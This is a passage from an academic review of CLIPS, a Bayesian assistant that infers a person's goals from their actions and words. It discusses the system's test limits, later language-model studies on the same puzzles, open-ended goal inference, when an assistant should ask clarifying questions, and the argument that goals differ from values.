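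An instruction therefore seems to matter most at the start, when the principal has done little and the assistant has to commit to a course of action. The principal's later actions can provide much of the same information if the assistant can see them and its early mistakes are easy to undo. Fetching the wrong plate is easier to undo than using up a key. The paper's main result, that CLIPS is 1.26 to 1.68 times faster than the alternatives, applies only to assistants that stop learning after the instruction.

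In the same tests, CLIPS did almost as well with fixed probabilities as with updated ones, so once it has inferred the goal behind a request, it could keep helping after the person leaves the room.

### Weaknesses of the design

The researchers who designed CLIPS also wrote its test problems, including the principal's words, so the problems test the kinds of ambiguity the designers had in mind. The tests can't show how often people say things that match no command on CLIPS's list. The designers also fitted part of the system to the tests by starting the household version with different assumptions about the rationality parameter β, to match the less efficient actions in the household problems.

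The tests used 30 puzzles and 25 household problems, so one unusual case can noticeably change an average, as the livelock did. The largest differences are well beyond this noise. In the puzzle, for example, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability 0.19 higher than the words-only version did, and each of the two probabilities had a standard error of 0.05.

The literal listener also used a different language model in each of the two settings. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 before the household tests, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used davinci-002 and made its probabilities less spread out to imitate the withdrawn model.

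OpenAI's withdrawal of curie limits what others can check. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues released their code along with the problems, the recorded actions and instructions, the animations and the experiment scripts. Other researchers can still rerun the actions-only version, which needs no language model. To rerun CLIPS itself, they would need to replace curie with another model that returns the probability of a given sentence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expected davinci-002 to give similar results, but a base model with openly available weights would be safer, since no company could withdraw it.

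### Newer models on the same puzzle

The GPT-4V result is now mainly of historical interest, because the model was a preview from late 2023 and many of its errors came from misreading the picture. It cited labels that weren't there and missed which doors blocked which gems. In one answer, it reasoned that someone who asks for the red key must want the red gem. But it reasoned consistently about what keys and doors are for, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the grid.

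Later work supports them. In *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave GPT-4 text versions of 25 of the CLIPS grids and 14 worked examples. They wrote a wider set of 55 instructions, some impossible or irrelevant, such as "Can you dance?" One version of the prompt also included norms based on the philosopher H. P. Grice's maxims of conversation, under which speakers should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. The model got 95 per cent of the required actions right with the norms and 75 per cent without them.

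These scores are not comparable with those of CLIPS, because GPT-4 could ask the principal to choose when an instruction was ambiguous, whereas CLIPS has to work out the answer. The first author was also the only person who scored the responses. GPT-4 still misread the grid at times.

A second study by the same team, *Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025), is closer to the original task. It uses 16 grids adapted from CLIPS and 20 new instructions, and the assistant must infer the goal from the principal's movements and words. With seven worked examples and some extra rules in the prompt, GPT-4o identified the goal in 85 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 80 per cent. The 52 students who did the same task averaged 80 per cent. Gemma-3-27B, a smaller model, scored 30 per cent.

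But the students had seen only two worked problems. When the models were given the same two and no extra rules, GPT-4o's score fell to 50 per cent and DeepSeek-R1's to 60. Each problem is worth five percentage points, so GPT-4o's lead over the students is one problem.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have also done well when given pictures. In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) tested models on 30 two-player puzzles, some of them new. The goal judgements of OpenAI's o3 correlated with people's at 0.81, and GPT-4o's at 0.36. The team's own system, LIRAS, scored 0.78, too close to o3's score to tell which did better.

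LIRAS uses a language model to write the world description and the list of goals, which CLIPS's designers wrote by hand, and then infers the goal by inverse planning. Its results were steadier than o3's when the rules changed. In single-player puzzles where one key could open every door of its colour, o3's correlation fell to 0.52, while LIRAS's was 0.75. But the task was only to judge goals, so it doesn't show whether o3 would have chosen the right key to fetch.

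In *ProToM*, Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the puzzle to test a program that watches several agents with separate goals and tells them when they could help one another. The program infers the agents' goals by inverse planning, then chooses the message with the highest expected benefit. The language and reasoning models they tested sent more messages and had lower success rates than the program, often because their advice was badly timed or didn't fit the situation.

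None of these studies ran CLIPS, and there appears to be no published test of a newer model on the original 30 puzzles with their original instructions. Such a test would be easy to set up, since the animations and instructions are public and there are published human averages to compare against. A fair comparison would give the new model the whole animation and several solved examples, which GPT-4V did not get.

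## What the method can learn about what a person wants

CLIPS estimates the principal's goal, which is one of four gems in the puzzle or one of 6 or 12 tasks in the household. It also estimates β, which describes how reliably the principal plans. In the puzzle, it also estimates which of four cost functions best describes how the principal wants to share the work.

The cost functions come closest to preferences in the everyday sense. All four set the cost of waiting at 0.6, but two set the cost of the principal's steps at 2 and the other two set it at 1. If the principal stands still while the robot crosses the grid, the two functions with the higher step cost fit better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues added the cost functions so that an unusual division of labour wouldn't mislead CLIPS about the goal, and they report results for the goal and the help but not for the inferred cost function. In the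 household setting, every action costs 1 for both players, so CLIPS can't infer how the principal wants to share the work.

If CLIPS gives the red gem a probability of 0.7 and the blue gem 0.3, those numbers describe the assistant's uncertainty about which gem the principal is after, not how much the principal wants each one. CLIPS can't represent a principal who prefers the red gem but would settle for the blue one if the red took too long.

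Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this as inverse reinforcement learning within a single episode. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour, and researchers usually apply it to a stored set of expert demonstrations. CLIPS uses behaviour from only one task and starts each new task from the same prior. If a principal left all the walking to the robot in ten puzzles, CLIPS would still begin the eleventh with the four cost functions equally likely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest learning the prior from past data.

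### When people plan badly

In one of the 30 puzzles, the principal took a poor route to the gem they wanted. CLIPS inferred the wrong goal and confidently took the wrong actions.

Estimating β doesn't fully protect against this, because β can account for carelessness but not for a consistent mistake. In the earlier corridor example, the red gem is on the left and the blue gem is on the right. Suppose someone who wants the blue gem walks five steps left by mistake. At β = 0, where people act at random, each step left has a probability of 1/2, so all five have a probability of 1/32, and any higher β makes them less likely. If the goal were red, a high β would make the same five steps almost certain, so the steps are still evidence for red.

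The best remedy in the published results is to keep watching the principal. When CLIPS kept updating its probabilities, its precision and recall in the puzzle both rose to 1.00, so the principal's later moves must have corrected the error. However, the principal was simulated, and those moves came from a near-optimal plan, which matches CLIPS's model of the principal. A real person might keep making the same kind of mistake.

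*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that people's mistakes are often systematic. For example, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities. Designers could build the known biases into the human model, but they might miss some. A program could instead learn the biases along with the preferences, but behaviour alone can't separate the two. The paper cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule out absurd ones, such as that people are trying to get what they least want.

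Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues recommend assuming that mistakes come from a sensible use of limited time and mental effort. The group's 2020 system similarly modelled people as planning only a limited distance ahead. CLIPS searches much further, so it models something closer to a person who knows the best route and sometimes fails to take it. A limited planner might have explained the failed puzzle, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't report trying one in CLIPS.

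### Goals that are not on the list

CLIPS can help only with goals on its list. A longer list takes more computation, because CLIPS has to plan for every goal. Several newer systems instead propose a few likely goals as they go along.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* extends the 2020 system to the game Block Words, in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word and an observer guesses the word. The blocks in each scene can spell between 145 and 807 English words. The program proposes words that complete the letters already stacked, so when the player puts "i" on top of "nk", it may propose "pink". It then checks each proposal by inverse planning. If the player next puts "t" on the "p" block, "pink" becomes unlikely, because a player spelling it would not cover a letter they needed.

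The program keeps a small set of weighted guesses. The weight of a new guess is the joint probability of the word and the observed moves, divided by the probability that the program would propose that word. Without this division, words that the program is more likely to propose would get too much weight.

In a test with 100 people and 16 scenes, the version that kept two guesses matched people's guesses best. It scored 0.35 for overlap, where 1 means identical. An exact calculation over every word scored 0.31, and two halves of the human group scored 0.44 when compared with each other.

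The program gains speed by being less exact. Its results vary from run to run, and it gives no weight to words it never proposes. It also relies on a dictionary and on statistics of English spelling, and a kitchen has no ready equivalent of these. It uses only actions as evidence, and it doesn't help the player.

Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, use a language model to write the goals in ordinary English. Their system, GOOD (Goals from Open-ended Dialogue), also handles goals that change during a conversation. A shopper may start with "buy cake ingredients", refine this to "vanilla cake for 12", and later add "no dairy". After each exchange, the language model proposes new sets of goals and removes unlikely ones. In one version of GOOD, it then compares the remaining sets in pairs, and each set's score is its share of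 the points awarded in these comparisons.

An earlier thesis on the same system, *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024), used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal. The tournament replaces that calculation with the language model's judgements. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or that it converges.

They also tested the ranking separately on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the 20 candidate goals included rewordings of the right answer, the tournament put one of them first every time. When the language model had to generate ten candidates itself, the success rate fell to 33 per cent. At least in this test, the main difficulty was getting the right goal onto the list. CLIPS avoids that difficulty when designers can write a complete list, as they could for the gem puzzle.

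GOOD uses only conversation as evidence. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes BALI (Bidirectional Action–Language Inference), a system that uses both conversation and actions. A robot and a person take turns preparing a meal, and the person states preferences such as "sweet" or "breakfast". A language model lists plausible dishes and revises the list after each action. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and chooses actions that a language model rates as relevant to those dishes and preferences.

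Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated sessions. When BALI asked no questions, its top guess was right 57.5 per cent of the time, hardly better than GOOD's 56.7 per cent. But its top three guesses included the right recipe 98 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GOOD, and the robot added 4.9 unnecessary steps per session, compared with 13.4. With about two questions per session, BALI's top guess was right 75 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the language model.

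The study also gives a rough idea of how much an open list of possible goals reduces BALI's efficiency. When BALI had the 30 possible recipes in advance, unnecessary steps fell from 4.9 to 1.9 without any questions. The simulated people never made mistakes, so these tests don't cover people who plan badly. Ghose and colleagues also ran three trials with a real robot, in which each step took 12 to 14 seconds to compute.

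BALI and the current version of GOOD rely on a language model to assess how well a goal fits the evidence. LIRAS combines their approach with that of CLIPS by using a language model to list the goals and inverse planning to weigh them.

### Asking instead of guessing

CLIPS never acts to gain information, which can lead to higher-cost plans. In the three-gem example, it takes key 2, at an expected cost of 12.0. If it knew the goal, it would take key 1 for gem A, at a cost of 10, and key 2 for gem B or C, at a cost of 12, so the expected cost would be 10.7. A question that settled the goal would therefore be worth asking if it cost less than 1.3. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extending CLIPS to ask questions, which would require it to plan for how the answers might change its beliefs.

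REVOIR, the assistant by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues that rates possible intentions from 0 to 10, compares asking a question with acting immediately. For each possible question, it simulates the answers that users with different intentions might give, then estimates how good its best action would be after each answer. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for making the user read and answer the question, is better than the expected result of acting immediately.

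This rule can leave some uncertainty unresolved. In the plates example, the assistant doesn't need to know about the bowls before fetching the forks, so it has no reason to ask. BALI uses a cruder rule, asking when its uncertainty about the goal is high enough to justify an interruption, even if the answer wouldn't change its next action.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the difference on ambiguous factual questions. With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty came close to REVOIR's accuracy but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. REVOIR asked fewer questions in another version of the test, where users could correct a wrong answer, because answering and waiting for a correction was often as informative as asking.

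The household test used ADAPT, a text simulation in which the assistant cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent, while asking roughly five times as many questions.

REVOIR needed no training, but its prompt included example user profiles. The 59 per cent figure is for users whose profiles were among the examples, so the 56 per cent figure for new users is a better guide to how it would do with strangers. Without the examples, it satisfied 49.5 per cent of new users' preferences, about as many as an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

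Language models played the users in these tests, so the results don't show how real people would respond to the questions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, and in the household test it had to ask all its questions before it started cooking. It can't learn from watching the user work either, because the user leaves all the physical tasks to the assistant. CLIPS could add what it infers from a user's actions, and CLIPS could use REVOIR's rule to decide when to ask a question, although Nguyen-Hien and colleagues don't propose this combination.

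### Goals and values

An assistant that identified every goal correctly would still not know why the person had those goals. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that this matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. A preference only ranks one option above another, though researchers often treat preferences as the basis of values. People form preferences from reasons, which draw on concepts such as health, honesty and beauty. A system that doesn't know those reasons is unlikely to predict what someone would endorse when new options appear.

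Suppose a person is setting a table. CLIPS can infer that they want three forks, but if the drawer holds only two, it can't judge whether a spoon or a pair of chopsticks would do instead, because that depends on what the person needs the third fork for.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues also argue that people can't always weigh their values on a single scale. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy where they are at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They may think that neither option is better, but also that the two aren't equally good. A slightly higher salary abroad wouldn't settle the choice, though it would if the options were equally good.

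CLIPS would treat this indecision as its own uncertainty about a goal the person already had. It would divide its probability between the two options and take the action with the lowest expected cost. That action might push the person towards one of the options. According to Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, a good assistant would help the person make an informed choice and stay neutral about which option is best.

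This criticism counts against the idea that an assistant could learn a person's values simply by adding more goals to the list. It doesn't undermine CLIPS in the tasks its designers gave it. The paper accepts that a single scale is often reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade one value against another, and setting a table is a similar task.

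Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues propose aligning an assistant with standards for good assistance, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. The assistant would still need to infer what each user wants, and they suggest structured models of human decision-making could help. CLIPS could provide such a model, but its own standard of good assistance is only to reach the principal's goal at the lowest cost.

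That standard considers only the principal and the assistant. If the principal wanted a kitchen knife to hurt someone, CLIPS would work out the most efficient way to provide it. It would also take the last three forks from a neighbour who needed them, unless its designers had written the rules of the world to prevent it.

### Learning norms from behaviour

One reply is that an assistant could use the same method to infer more than goals. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a program could work back from people's decisions to the concepts they use to evaluate their options. They warn that decisions alone may not provide enough evidence, but think language models could supply some of the missing evidence because they have learned how people use evaluative words.

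*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) applies the approach to norms. Its learning agents assume that most others follow a shared set of rules while pursuing their own desires. A newcomer can then infer what the rules require or forbid by observing when others comply and when they don't. In simulations, groups of agents that started with different beliefs about the norms could also converge on shared ones.

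The reasoning resembles goal inference. Suppose, for example, that 80 per cent of people would cut across a lawn if no rule forbade it, but only 10 per cent would if one did. An observer who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of such a rule then sees four people in a row walk around the lawn. This is about 410 times as likely if the rule exists (0.9⁴ against 0.2⁴), so the probability of the rule rises to about 81 per cent.

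CLIPS as it stands could not infer a norm such as keeping off the lawn, because it observes only one person doing one task. It would interpret a detour around the lawn as carelessness or evidence of a different goal. To learn norms, it would need to observe other people and include rules among its hypotheses. It would also need to consider those rules when choosing its own actions, because it currently minimises only the cost of reaching the goal.

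Even then, it would learn which rules people follow, not whether they should follow them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues note that many social norms are oppressive. At a segregated lunch counter, an observer using this method could correctly infer the seating rule from where people sat, but the calculation would treat that rule the same way as a rule about waiting in line.
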